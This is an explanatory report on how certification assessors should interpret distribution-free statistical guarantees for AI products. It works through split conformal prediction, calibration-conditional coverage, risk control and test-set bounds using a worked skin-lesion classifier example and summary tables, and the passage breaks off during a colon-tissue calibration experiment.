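# How Regulators Should Weigh Distribution-Free Statistical Guarantees in AI Certification

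## What the guarantees promise and what certification decides

A distribution-free statistical guarantee is a limit on how often a prediction system errs. It holds regardless of how the data are distributed or how good the model is. Manufacturers can now attach such guarantees to AI products. For software that reads medical images, a typical claim is that the true diagnosis appears in the displayed list at least 95% of the time. Many of these claims rely on conformal prediction, a technique from the 1990s that takes a few lines of code and whose central theorem can be proved in about half a page. There is less agreement on how much weight regulators should give such a claim when deciding whether a product may be sold.

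### The decision and the people who make it

In certification, a manufacturer files evidence that its product meets the legal requirements, and a regulator, an independent body or the manufacturer itself judges whether the evidence is good enough. This report calls whoever makes that judgment the assessor, because the statistical questions are the same in each case.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares a low- or moderate-risk medical device with a similar one already on the market, classifies it anew if none exists, and requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness for a high-risk device, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. In the European Union, a national authority must grant type approval for a new vehicle model, whereas in the United States the manufacturer itself certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety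 standards. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems mostly check their own compliance, but an outside body assesses some biometric systems, and AI inside products that have their own EU safety law goes through the existing procedure for those products, according to the online guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment*.

In EU law, a conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements. A product that passes carries the CE marking. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU state designates to carry out these assessments. A medical device's risk class determines whether the manufacturer must involve a notified body before affixing the marking, according to a document in the register of the Council of the EU. The notified body typically audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reviews technical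 files on risk, software and usability, according to *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment*, a EUPATI training page for patients. A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives a presumption of conformity once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

A statistical guarantee is one argument among many in this process. The average submission on the FDA's comparative route, the 510(k), is now more than 1,000 pages long. The legal tests rarely contain a number that a guarantee could meet. For its highest-risk class, the FDA asks for "valid scientific evidence" of reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the intended use (*How to Study and Market Your Device*). *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for statistical certification, notes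 that the AI Act requires technical documentation on risk management and accuracy but leaves the form of the evidence open. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) adds that the Act doesn't fix the confidence at which a claim must hold, or for how long. An assessor who accepts the whole proof must therefore still decide whether the probability satisfies the legal test, with little help from the law.

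### Nine scores and a threshold

The method needs labelled cases, meaning cases for which somebody has established the right answer. The manufacturer divides them into three sets that don't overlap. The model learns from the training set. The manufacturer uses the calibration set to fix the threshold on which the guarantee depends. The test set is reserved for measuring the finished system.

The system then gives a prediction set instead of a single answer. The set is a list of possible answers, or an interval if the answer is a number. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer.

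The nonconformity score connects the model to the prediction set. It is a number that rises as a proposed answer fits the case less well. For a classifier, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) starts with the simplest choice, one minus the probability the model assigns to the answer. If the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.93, the score is 0.07, and if it gave only 0.17, the score is 0.83.

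Suppose a small classifier labels skin lesions as naevus (an ordinary mole), melanoma or keratosis (a benign growth). The manufacturer has nine calibration cases and wants 80% coverage. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, then works as follows.

1. Train the model on the training set and leave it alone from then on.
2. Compute the score of the correct diagnosis for each of the nine calibration cases, and sort the results. Say they are 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.83.
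3. Multiply the number of cases plus one by the target: 10 × 0.8 = 8. The threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.58. Where the product is not a whole number, round it up.
4. For a new lesion, compute the score of every possible diagnosis and display each one whose score is at most 0.58.

Suppose the model gives a new lesion probabilities of 0.50 for naevus, 0.44 for melanoma and 0.06 for keratosis. The scores are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.94, so the doctor sees "naevus or melanoma". With probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, she sees only "naevus". With 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the scores are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75, so no diagnosis passes and the list is empty. The rule allows empty lists, and they count as misses. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a variant with a different score that always keeps at least one answer.

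The same steps work when a system predicts a number. If it estimates a distance, the score can be the absolute error of the estimate, and the prediction set is every distance within the threshold of the estimate.

### Why the eighth score is enough

The argument uses only the ranks of the scores. The new lesion's score for its true diagnosis and the nine calibration scores make ten in total, and we assume for now that no two are equal. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the other nine except that it came last, its score has a one in ten chance of holding each rank, from smallest to largest.

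The true diagnosis appears in the displayed list exactly when its score is no larger than the eighth smallest calibration score, that is, when it is among the eight smallest of the ten scores. Its score has a one in ten chance of taking each rank, so the list includes the true diagnosis with probability 80%.

Statisticians have a precise version of "nothing distinguishes the new case", which they call exchangeability. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint probability distribution. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable. Random draws without replacement from a finite archive are too, although they are dependent because each record taken out changes what remains. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that exchangeable cases all share one distribution but need not be independent,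 so exchangeability is a weaker condition than the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed data.

In general terms, let n be the number of calibration cases and α the tolerated error rate, so that the target is 1 − α. Let the threshold be the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, then

P(the prediction set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

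If in addition the scores have no ties, the probability equals k/(n + 1) exactly, and therefore

P(the prediction set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Statisticians call the probability in these formulas marginal coverage because it averages over both the new case and all the calibration sets the manufacturer might have drawn. Other methods give different kinds of guarantees, and the difference matters a good deal for a product that ships with a single calibration.

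The "plus one" in the rule counts the new case, which is ranked along with the calibration cases. With ten calibration cases and an 80% target, there are eleven scores to rank, and 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to the ninth smallest score and gives 9/11, or 81.8%. It is easy to leave out the "plus one" and choose the eighth smallest score, because eight is 80% of ten, but that gives only 8/11, or 72.7%.

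The rule also needs at least 19 calibration cases before it can exclude any answer at a 95% target. With nine cases, for example, the product is 9.5, which rounds up to ten, and there is no tenth score. By convention the threshold is then infinite and the system displays every possible answer. The guarantee still holds, but trivially, so a manufacturer can advertise a guarantee "for any sample size" even when the sample is too small for the system to exclude anything.

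When scores tie, the upper bound on coverage can fail, but the lower bound still holds. Ties arise when scores are coarse, for instance because the software rounds its probabilities to whole percentages. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), which applies the method to language models, explains that if several calibration scores equal the threshold, every new case with that score is covered too, and coverage can rise well above the target. The extra coverage doesn't compromise safety, but it may make the lists longer. The standard remedy is to add a tiny amount of random noise to the scores.

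Hypothesis tests can produce the same lists. The p-value for each candidate diagnosis is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the candidate's, plus one, divided by n + 1. It tests the hypothesis that the new lesion, with that diagnosis, belongs with the calibration cases. In the first example above, melanoma scored 0.56. Two calibration scores are at least that large, so its p-value is 3/10, which is above the tolerated error of 0.2, and melanoma stays on the list. Keratosis scored 0.94 and has a p-value of 1/10, so it drops out. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the two procedures always agree.

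### What "distribution-free" takes away and what it leaves

Classical error bars usually depend on assumptions, such as that the errors follow a bell curve, that the model approaches the truth as data accumulate, or that the sample is large enough for the formula to be accurate. Conformal prediction needs none of these. The rank argument holds for a score with any distribution, for a neural network that nobody can analyse, and for a sample of nine. This is a real gain for an assessor, because assumptions about how medical or traffic data are distributed are hard to check and easy to dispute.

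But the guarantee holds for a bad model as well as for a good one, so it is no evidence that the model is good. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of scores that are pure random noise, which produce random sets of answers just large enough to reach the target coverage. Similarly, a system that showed every possible diagnosis to a randomly chosen 95% of patients and a blank screen to the rest would have exactly 95% coverage and no clinical value. The quality of the model is reflected in the size of the sets, which Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, treat as the real measure of performance for such systems. An assessor can learn very little from a coverage figure without a figure for set size.

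The guarantee still requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable given the training data. The calibration cases therefore must not have influenced the model. A model generally fits the cases it learned from better than new ones, so scores from training cases are too small and make the threshold too low. The new patient must also resemble another draw from the same source as the calibration cases, which calculations on the calibration set cannot establish. Exchangeability holds by design if a hospital picks 1,001 records at random from its archive and treats one of them as the new patient. But when the calibration cases come from one hospital and the patient from another, the assumption needs separate evidence.

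The theorem also applies only to the procedure as written, and software can depart from it. Bellotti and Zhao advise measuring coverage on separate data even though the mathematics guarantees it, because the test would reveal a programming error or a breach of exchangeability.

### From Moscow to the product file

Vladimir Vovk studied under Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow, where he worked on what it means for a finite sequence to be random. From 1996 to 1999, he developed conformal prediction with Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik. The original version retrained the model for every candidate answer, which is infeasible for a large neural network. Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version in 2002. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random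 World*, which they published with Gammerman in 2005. The mathematics is related to the tolerance regions that Samuel Wilks studied in the early 1940s.

For years the method stayed within a small community. Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues introduced it to American statisticians in the following decade. The 2021 tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates, which included runnable code with each example, introduced it to machine-learning engineers and helped make it accessible to product teams.

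### The example device

Suppose a manufacturer files for approval of a skin-lesion classifier. A doctor photographs a lesion, and the software displays a list of possible diagnoses with a coverage target of 95%. The manufacturer calibrated it on 1,000 cases, of which 50 were malignant. These numbers are invented but realistic.

The rule gives 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, so the threshold is the 951st smallest score. Without ties, marginal coverage is 951/1,001, or 95.005%. The general upper bound is just under 95.1%, which leaves a narrower range than with nine scores. The 950th score would have given 94.9%, a shortfall too small to matter to a patient but enough to make the 95% claim false. By construction, the true diagnosis falls outside the list in 49 of the 1,000 calibration cases.

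Real systems behave this way in the laboratory. Bellotti and Zhao trained a neural network on a public collection of skin-lesion images and applied split conformal prediction at targets of 80% and 90%. Overall coverage was close to the target each time, but coverage in some groups of patients was not. They conclude that the method is a valuable tool for demonstrating reliability to regulators. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but worry that clinicians and regulators may read into a valid guarantee an assurance it does not give.

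The worry is reasonable, because the mistake is easy to make. Bellotti and Zhao imagine a patient whose prediction set at the 95% level is "disease B or disease D", and say this means there is a 95% probability that he has one of the two. The theorem does not support that reading, because the probability can differ from list to list. An empty list, like the one the small classifier above produced, has no chance of containing the true diagnosis, and a list of every possible diagnosis is certain to contain it, whatever the target. The 80% or 95% applies to the procedure, before anyone has seen the patient or the list.

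The doctor sees only the list. The assessor has to judge a product with a single fixed threshold, which will be used on thousands of patients, some of them with melanoma, in clinics that may have contributed no data to the calibration set. The theorem gives a probability for one new case, averaged over all the calibration sets the manufacturer could have drawn, not just the one it did. The assessor therefore has to work out which conclusions about the product the theorem supports.

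## Identify which guarantee is being claimed

A manufacturer that advertises its software as "guaranteed 95% reliable" may mean any of five mathematical results. These results often use the same data and nearly the same wording, but the probability may describe the device submitted for certification or only an average over devices the manufacturer might have built instead. The assessor should ask which quantities in the formula behind the claim are random and which are fixed.

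### The average device and the device in the file

The marginal guarantee of split conformal prediction is that P(the prediction set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α, where the calibration cases and the new case are random and the trained model is fixed. Kladny and colleagues point out that this probability suits a clinic that recalibrates its software on fresh cases before each round of patients. A manufacturer calibrates once, so an unlucky calibration set affects every patient.

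The coverage of the device as shipped is its calibration-conditional coverage, a single number that nobody knows exactly. Before calibration, this number is random. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it follows a Beta distribution if the cases are independent and no scores are tied, with parameters 951 and 50 for the example device. The average is 95.005%, which meets the marginal guarantee, but about 48% of possible calibration sets would produce a device with coverage below 95%.

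A guarantee for the frozen device therefore needs a confidence as well as a coverage level:

P(coverage of the frozen device ≥ 1 − E) ≥ 1 − δ, over the draw of the calibration cases.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that split conformal prediction gives guarantees of this kind without any change to the method. If the manufacturer calibrated on n cases at a nominal error rate ε, the statement holds whenever

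δ ≥ P(Bin(n, E) ≤ ⌊ε(n + 1) − 1⌋).

Here Bin(n, E) is the number of errors in n independent trials that each fail with probability E, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. For the example device, the right-hand number is 49. With E = 5%, δ is 0.48, so the manufacturer can claim 95% coverage for this device with only 52% confidence. With E = 6.2%, δ is just below 0.05, so the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the device covers at least 93.8% of new cases.

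*PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) reverses the calculation. It fixes the coverage at 1 − ε and the confidence at 1 − δ, then finds the largest number of calibration misses k for which P(Bin(n, ε) ≤ k) is below δ. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, 1,000 cases allow 38 misses. The threshold is then the 962nd smallest score instead of the 951st, which makes the lists somewhat longer.

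PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. "Approximately" refers to the 5% of errors and "probably" to the 95% confidence. Park and colleagues note that their theorem is equivalent to an earlier one by Vovk, so an assessor can't tell which guarantee a product has from the method named on its data sheet. The assessor should ask how many calibration misses the threshold allows.

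These guarantees assume independent draws from one population, a stricter condition than exchangeability. They also apply specifically to the split version of the method. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) found no comparable finite-sample result in the earlier literature for other distribution-free methods. A manufacturer that saves data by reusing training cases for calibration therefore can't assume that Vovk's formula applies.

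The word "conditional" needs checking too. Vovk distinguishes coverage given the training data (including the calibration set), coverage given the input and coverage given the true label. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) also distinguishes coverage for one calibration set from coverage for one input, such as a particular patient's photograph. A manufacturer that claims "conditional coverage" should state what the coverage is conditional on.

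### Limiting the errors that matter most

Coverage counts every omission equally, whether the list leaves out a melanoma or a harmless keratosis. Risk control assigns each outcome a loss, a number for how bad it is, and limits the expected loss, which statisticians call the risk. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a list of diagnoses for an MRI scan, where the loss for a mistake is 100 if the patient has had a stroke and 0.1 if the scan is normal.

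The stronger form of risk control holds with high probability:

P(risk of the frozen system ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ, over the draw of the calibration cases.

If the loss is one for a miss and zero otherwise, this is a guarantee of calibration-conditional coverage. For other losses, Bates and colleagues compute an upper confidence bound on the risk at each threshold, then pick the smallest threshold for which the bound is below α there and at every larger threshold. The loss must never rise as the list grows. Omissions meet this condition, but false alarms may not, because the share of displayed findings that are wrong can rise or fall as the software displays more.

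*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removed the condition by treating the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. Suppose the maker of the example device wants to use the 50 malignant calibration cases to show, with 95% confidence, that the software omits the correct diagnosis in at most 10% of malignant cases.

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data. Here they are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90. At 0.99 the device displays every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 1%, so higher thresholds mean longer lists.
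2. For each candidate, state the null hypothesis that the true rate of missed cancers is above 10%.
3. Count the missed cancers and compute a p-value. For a simple count, this is the probability of so few misses if the true rate were exactly 10%.
4. Correct for the number of tests, and keep the thresholds whose null hypotheses the corrected test rejects.
5. Choose any threshold that passes.

Invented results might look like this:

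| Threshold | Cancers missed, out of 50 | p-value | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.005 | 3.4 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 0.005 | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.034 | 2.1 |
| 0.93 | 2 | 0.112 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 0.431 | 1.6 |

Without a correction, five tests that each have a 5% chance of passing a bad threshold could have up to a 25% chance of passing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of candidates, so a p-value must be at most 0.01, and only the thresholds 0.99 and 0.97 pass. In fixed-sequence testing, the manufacturer sets the order in advance, starting with the most cautious threshold, then tests each one at the full 0.05 and stops at the first failure. Now 0.95 passes as well, and testing stops at 0.93. No division is necessary because a bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

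Because the guarantee covers all the passing thresholds at once, the manufacturer may compare them on the same data and choose the one that gives the shortest lists, which is 0.95.

The choice of p-value can decide the result. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) presents its procedure with the p-value exp(−2m(α − q)²), where m is the number of cases and q is the observed miss rate, for q below α. With α = 0.1, 50 cases and no misses, this formula gives 0.37, so no threshold could ever pass, while the exact binomial calculation gives 0.005. Bates and colleagues say to always use the exact calculation when the loss can only be zero or one.

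The method may return no threshold at all. If the limit were 5%, even zero misses in 50 cases would give a p-value of 0.077, which is above the 0.05 cutoff for 95% confidence. When this happens, the assessor should ask what the manufacturer did next. The limit and the confidence have to be set in advance, so a manufacturer that failed at 5% and then moved to 10% on the same cases can't claim the full 95% confidence.

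### Control of the average only

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee under a very similar name:

E(loss on the new case) ≤ α, over the draw of the calibration cases and the new case.

The rule picks the smallest threshold at which (n × average calibration loss + B)/(n + 1) is at most α, where B is the largest possible loss. Marginal coverage is the special case in which the loss is one for a miss and zero otherwise. For 50 cancers and a 10% limit, the condition is (misses + 1)/51 ≤ 0.10, which allows four misses, whereas *Learn then Test* allowed one in the same 50 cases. With four misses allowed, the manufacturer could use the 0.90 threshold and show only 1.6 diagnoses on average. If the manufacturer could set the threshold at any value instead of choosing from five, about 43% of calibrations would produce a device that misses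 more than 10% of cancers.

The paper's experiment on medical images shows the same spread. The researchers pooled five public collections of gut polyp images and calibrated on 1,000 images to keep the average share of polyp pixels missed to at most 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed had a mean of 9.87% and a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The mean met the limit, but with that much variation many individual splits must have exceeded it, and a manufacturer ships only one calibration.

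Control of the average can also fail when raising the threshold sometimes increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit was set. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any higher one, which restores the guarantee but can make the system much more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this method with smoothing out the rises in the average loss, which gives a lower curve but lacks the finite-sample correction in the thresholding rule.

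*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the guarantee to stability, which roughly means that no single case strongly affects the chosen setting. Steadily falling losses have this property automatically. A manufacturer making a claim about false alarms should either demonstrate stability or use a method that does not need it, such as *Learn then Test*.

### Counting errors on a test set

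The exact binomial bound needs no special calibration method. The manufacturer freezes the system, runs it on n test cases that played no part in building it, and counts k errors. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934, is the largest error rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

U = max{p : P(Bin(n, p) ≤ k) ≥ δ}

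P(true error rate ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ, over the draw of the test set.

If the example device missed the true diagnosis in 49 of 1,000 test cases, U would be 6.2% at 95% confidence. The calibration-conditional formula gave the same figure, and Vovk remarks on how similar the two results are. However, only the test can reveal a programming error, because calibration adjusts the threshold to produce exactly 49 misses, while testing keeps the threshold fixed and lets the number of misses vary.

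Vovk adds that several researchers have found such hold-out estimates surprisingly hard to beat. The bound also works for any error that an assessor can count, however the manufacturer built the system. But it depends on the manufacturer using the test set properly. If the manufacturer tests ten versions on the same cases, the chance that at least one of the 95% bounds is wrong can be as high as 50%. The version with the fewest errors is also the one most likely to have benefited from chance. An assessor should ask how many versions the manufacturer tried and whether it corrected the confidence level for that number.

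### Bounds computed from the training data

A generalisation bound limits the error on new cases by using the cases from which the model learned. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the general form:

P(true error ≤ training error + penalty) ≥ 1 − δ, over the draw of the training set.

The penalty corrects for the model's better fit to its own training cases, and it grows with the model's ability to fit any labels it is given. The classical versions of this guarantee appeal to manufacturers because they require no held-out labelled data.

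The oldest such bounds measure this freedom by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of models can label in every possible way. Large neural networks are flexible enough to memorise their training data, so their training error is weak evidence of how they will perform on new cases.

In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer networks to classify photographs of house numbers, adding a term to the training objective that pushed apart the network's internal representations of images of the same digit. Training accuracy still reached nearly 100%, but test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the training error has to hold for these networks as well as for useful ones, so it must allow a test error near 90%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous.

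The bound is loose even for a single adjustable threshold, which has a VC dimension of 1. Park and colleagues give the penalty as √((ln 2n + 1 − ln(δ/4))/n). With 1,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, the penalty is 11.4 percentage points, so the bound could not support a claim of a 5% error rate even if the device made no mistakes. Supporting that claim would take about 5,900 cases without a mistake, whereas the exact binomial calculation needs 59.

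PAC-Bayes bounds measure the model's freedom differently. The developer chooses a distribution P over possible models before seeing the data and ends up with a distribution Q after training. For losses between zero and one,

average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. KL(Q‖P) measures how far training moved the distribution. With 50,000 training images, it must stay below about 1,000 to keep the penalty under ten percentage points, which is hard for a network with millions of weights. Dziugaite (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, nevertheless obtained meaningful bounds by training the network to minimise the bound itself. On handwritten digits, according to figures collected by Göring and colleagues, the bound was about 17% for a network with 2.5% test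 error. By 2021 other researchers had brought it down to 2.3% for a test error of 1.4%.

These PAC-Bayes results apply to a stochastic network, which draws its weights at random from the distribution Q. A manufacturer normally ships fixed weights, so the bound may not apply to the product.

Newer bounds cover fixed networks. Bazinet and colleagues take a tight bound for a simpler stand-in model and add a limit on how often that model disagrees with the real network. The results below are for photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and a hundred classes (CIFAR-100).

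| Source | Data | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% |

For comparison, if a network misclassified 4.3% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that count alone would give an upper bound below 5% on its error rate. The new methods also need images beyond the original training set, though these don't need labels. Göring and colleagues got much tighter bounds when they built a simple classifier on the internal representations of a network already trained on other data and tested that classifier on held-out images. The smallest gap between error and bound on CIFAR-10 was then 0.5 percentage points, but this procedure is close to ordinary testing. The researchers warn against over-trust and write that such bounds should "inform, rather than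 unilaterally approve, high-stakes systems".

An assessor with a sound test set therefore gains little from a bound computed from the training data. Such a bound deserves more attention when labelled cases are too scarce to hold any back for testing, provided it applies to the network the manufacturer will ship.

### How aviation handled the question

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied performance guarantees for neural networks early, in two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight software. Their first report, published in March 2020, examined how networks generalise to new data and proposed a W-shaped development process, which adapts the V-shaped cycle of conventional aviation engineering to machine learning. The second project ended in May 2021, and EASA reissued that project's report in 2024.

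*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) places the performance guarantee at the stage where the developer evaluates a single trained model on the test set. It allows developers to evaluate several models at that stage, but only under careful control, because otherwise the generalisation guarantees become invalid. The guarantee must also still hold after the model moves from the development computer to the hardware on the aircraft. The safety assessment then combines the guarantee with other protections, such as monitoring during flight. A bound computed from training data would cover only part of this process. According to its disclaimer, the report creates no expectations about future certification.

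In December 2021, EASA published its first guidance for machine learning that assists humans, according to the agency. It then started a project to recommend methods and tools for meeting the requirements. The project's public report, *MLEAP final deliverable*, describes several areas as needing further research to find efficient and practicable means of compliance.

### Valid coverage can be useless

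A system that shows every possible diagnosis to a random 95% of patients and a blank screen to the rest is useless. Yet its coverage is 95% on average, among melanomas, in every age group and for each individual patient, because the random choice does not depend on anything about the patient. It satisfies stronger coverage guarantees than most real products can offer.

If such a device can name seven skin conditions, its average list contains 6.65 diagnoses. Vovk proves that any method guaranteeing 95% coverage for essentially every individual input, whatever the distribution, must list on average at least 95% of the possible labels, or 6.65 of the seven, when no exact input is likely to recur.

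A coverage claim therefore needs a figure for set size beside it, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) also recommends. But manufacturers can artificially reduce the average size. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two imaginary doctors, Alice and Bob, in a setting where 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob tells a random three quarters of his patients "zero to five years" and the rest "zero". Both are right 60% of the time, and Bob's average interval is shorter, at 3.75 years against 4, but he tells a quarter of his patients that they will recover at once. In experiments on real data, the same method shortened the average interval while coverage stayed valid.

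The assessor should therefore ask how the list sizes are distributed, including how many lists are empty and how many contain every option. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring coverage separately for each range of list sizes. For the seven-condition device, this would expose the trick, because coverage would be 100% among the full lists and 0% among the empty ones. Min and colleagues propose another check, running the same case several times to see whether the answer changes.

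Software that may decline to answer raises the same problem. A 2% error rate on the cases it answers is of little use if the software refers 90% of patients to a specialist, so the claim must include the abstention rate. A list of all seven conditions is in practice also an abstention, and the assessor should count it as one.

The table below lists the five claims, with the two forms of risk control in separate rows. It uses the example device's numbers, and the test result and risk limits are the ones invented above.

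| Claim | What is random | What is fixed | A sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal conformal coverage | Calibration set and new case | Trained model | "Averaged over possible calibrations, our procedure covers at least 95% of new cases." | "This device covers at least 95% of new cases." |
| Calibration-conditional coverage | Calibration set | Trained model and calibration rule | "We are 95% confident that this device covers at least 93.8% of new cases." | "This device covers at least 93.8% of melanomas." |
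| Risk control with high probability | Calibration set | Trained model, loss, limit and confidence | "We are 95% confident that this device misses at most 10% of cancers." | "If the list shows no cancer, the patient's chance of having one is at most 10%." |
| Risk control on average | Calibration set and new case | Trained model, loss and limit | "Averaged over possible calibrations, our procedure misses at most 10% of cancers." | "We are 95% confident that this device misses at most 10% of cancers." |
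| Exact binomial bound | Test set | The finished system | "We are 95% confident that this device errs in at most 6.2% of cases like those tested." | "The error rate will be at most 6.2% in any hospital." |
| Generalisation bound | Training set | Model family, training method and any prior distribution | "With 95% confidence, the error of the model covered by the bound is at most its training error plus the penalty." | "A PAC-Bayes bound for a randomised network also holds for the fixed network we ship." |

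## Check whether the sample supports the stated level

The example device meets its 95% target only on average over possible calibrations. To judge whether 1,000 cases support a claim of 95% for the one device in the file, the assessor needs to know how far the result of a single calibration can be from that average.

### How far one calibration can stray

Suppose the calibration cases are independent and no two scores are tied. For any score s, let F(s) be the share of all future cases whose true diagnosis scores at most s. A device with threshold s has true coverage F(s).

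Now replace each calibration score by its value of F, which is the score's percentile among all future cases. The percentile of a randomly drawn case is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the model and the data. The replacement also keeps the scores in the same order. The true coverage of the device is therefore the k-th smallest of n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and statisticians have long known how that behaves:

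true coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation for engineers who use fast approximations of aircraft simulations. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the Beta distribution still gives a lower bound on coverage when scores are tied.

An assessor can check any such claim with the binomial distribution, which every spreadsheet has. Coverage is below a level t exactly when at most n − k of the n random numbers are t or higher, so

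P(true coverage < t) = P(Bin(n, 1 − t) ≤ n − k).

The example device's coverage follows Beta(951, 50). With t = 95%, the formula gives the 48% chance of a shortfall mentioned earlier. Nine out of ten calibrations would give coverage between 93.8% and 96.1%, and one in a hundred would give coverage below about 93.3%. At 93.8%, the device would omit the true diagnosis for 620 of every 10,000 patients instead of 500.

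A larger sample barely changes the chance of a shortfall. For a 90% target, *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) lists that chance as 43% with 50 calibration cases and 48% with 500. The typical shortfall does shrink, roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. Assessors should therefore ask how far below the target the device could plausibly be.

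Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, because coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92% for a 90% target. That guideline is sensible for a claim about all patients together, but it doesn't help with a claim about cancers if only 50 of the 1,000 cases are malignant.

### Raising the threshold

The manufacturer can fix the shortfall by moving the threshold from the 951st score to the 962nd, as Park and colleagues do. Zwart's procedure finds the same rank by trying each in turn and keeping the lowest that reaches the required confidence. The confidence that coverage is at least 95% is 94.0% with the 961st score and 95.7% with the 962nd. Moving to the 962nd score raises average coverage to 96.1%.

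Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues use the same distribution in three ways, each of which suits a different stage of a file:

- If the manufacturer has the data but has not fixed the threshold, the formula gives the rank it needs, such as 962.
- If the device is already frozen, the formula gives the coverage that its makers can honestly claim, such as the 93.8% above.
- If the manufacturer is still collecting data, the formula gives the sample size. To keep the ordinary 95% rule and still be 95% confident of at least 94% coverage, it needs about 1,400 cases.

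Each of these statements describes long-run coverage. Coverage in a clinic's next 100 patients varies more. Even a device with a true coverage of exactly 95% has a 38% chance of missing six or more of those patients. Zwart therefore treats a promise about a fixed number of future patients as a separate, stricter claim. With 500 calibration cases and a 90% target, the ordinary rule allows 49 calibration misses. To promise at least 90% observed coverage in the next 100 patients, with 90% probability, the manufacturer can allow only 33 misses.

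### The colon tissue experiment

In December 2025, Kladny and colleagues used medical images to show how far coverage can fall below its target when the calibration set is small. They used a public collection of stained colon tissue images in nine classes, two of them associated with colorectal cancer. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images and split the rest into one part for calibration and another for measuring coverage. They then divided the calibration part into many small sets of 10, 50 or 200 images, calibrated the same classifier on each set with a 90% target, and measured the coverage of each resulting system.

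Average coverage was above 90% for all three sizes, as the theorem requires. But 19% of the ten-image calibrations had coverage below 85%.

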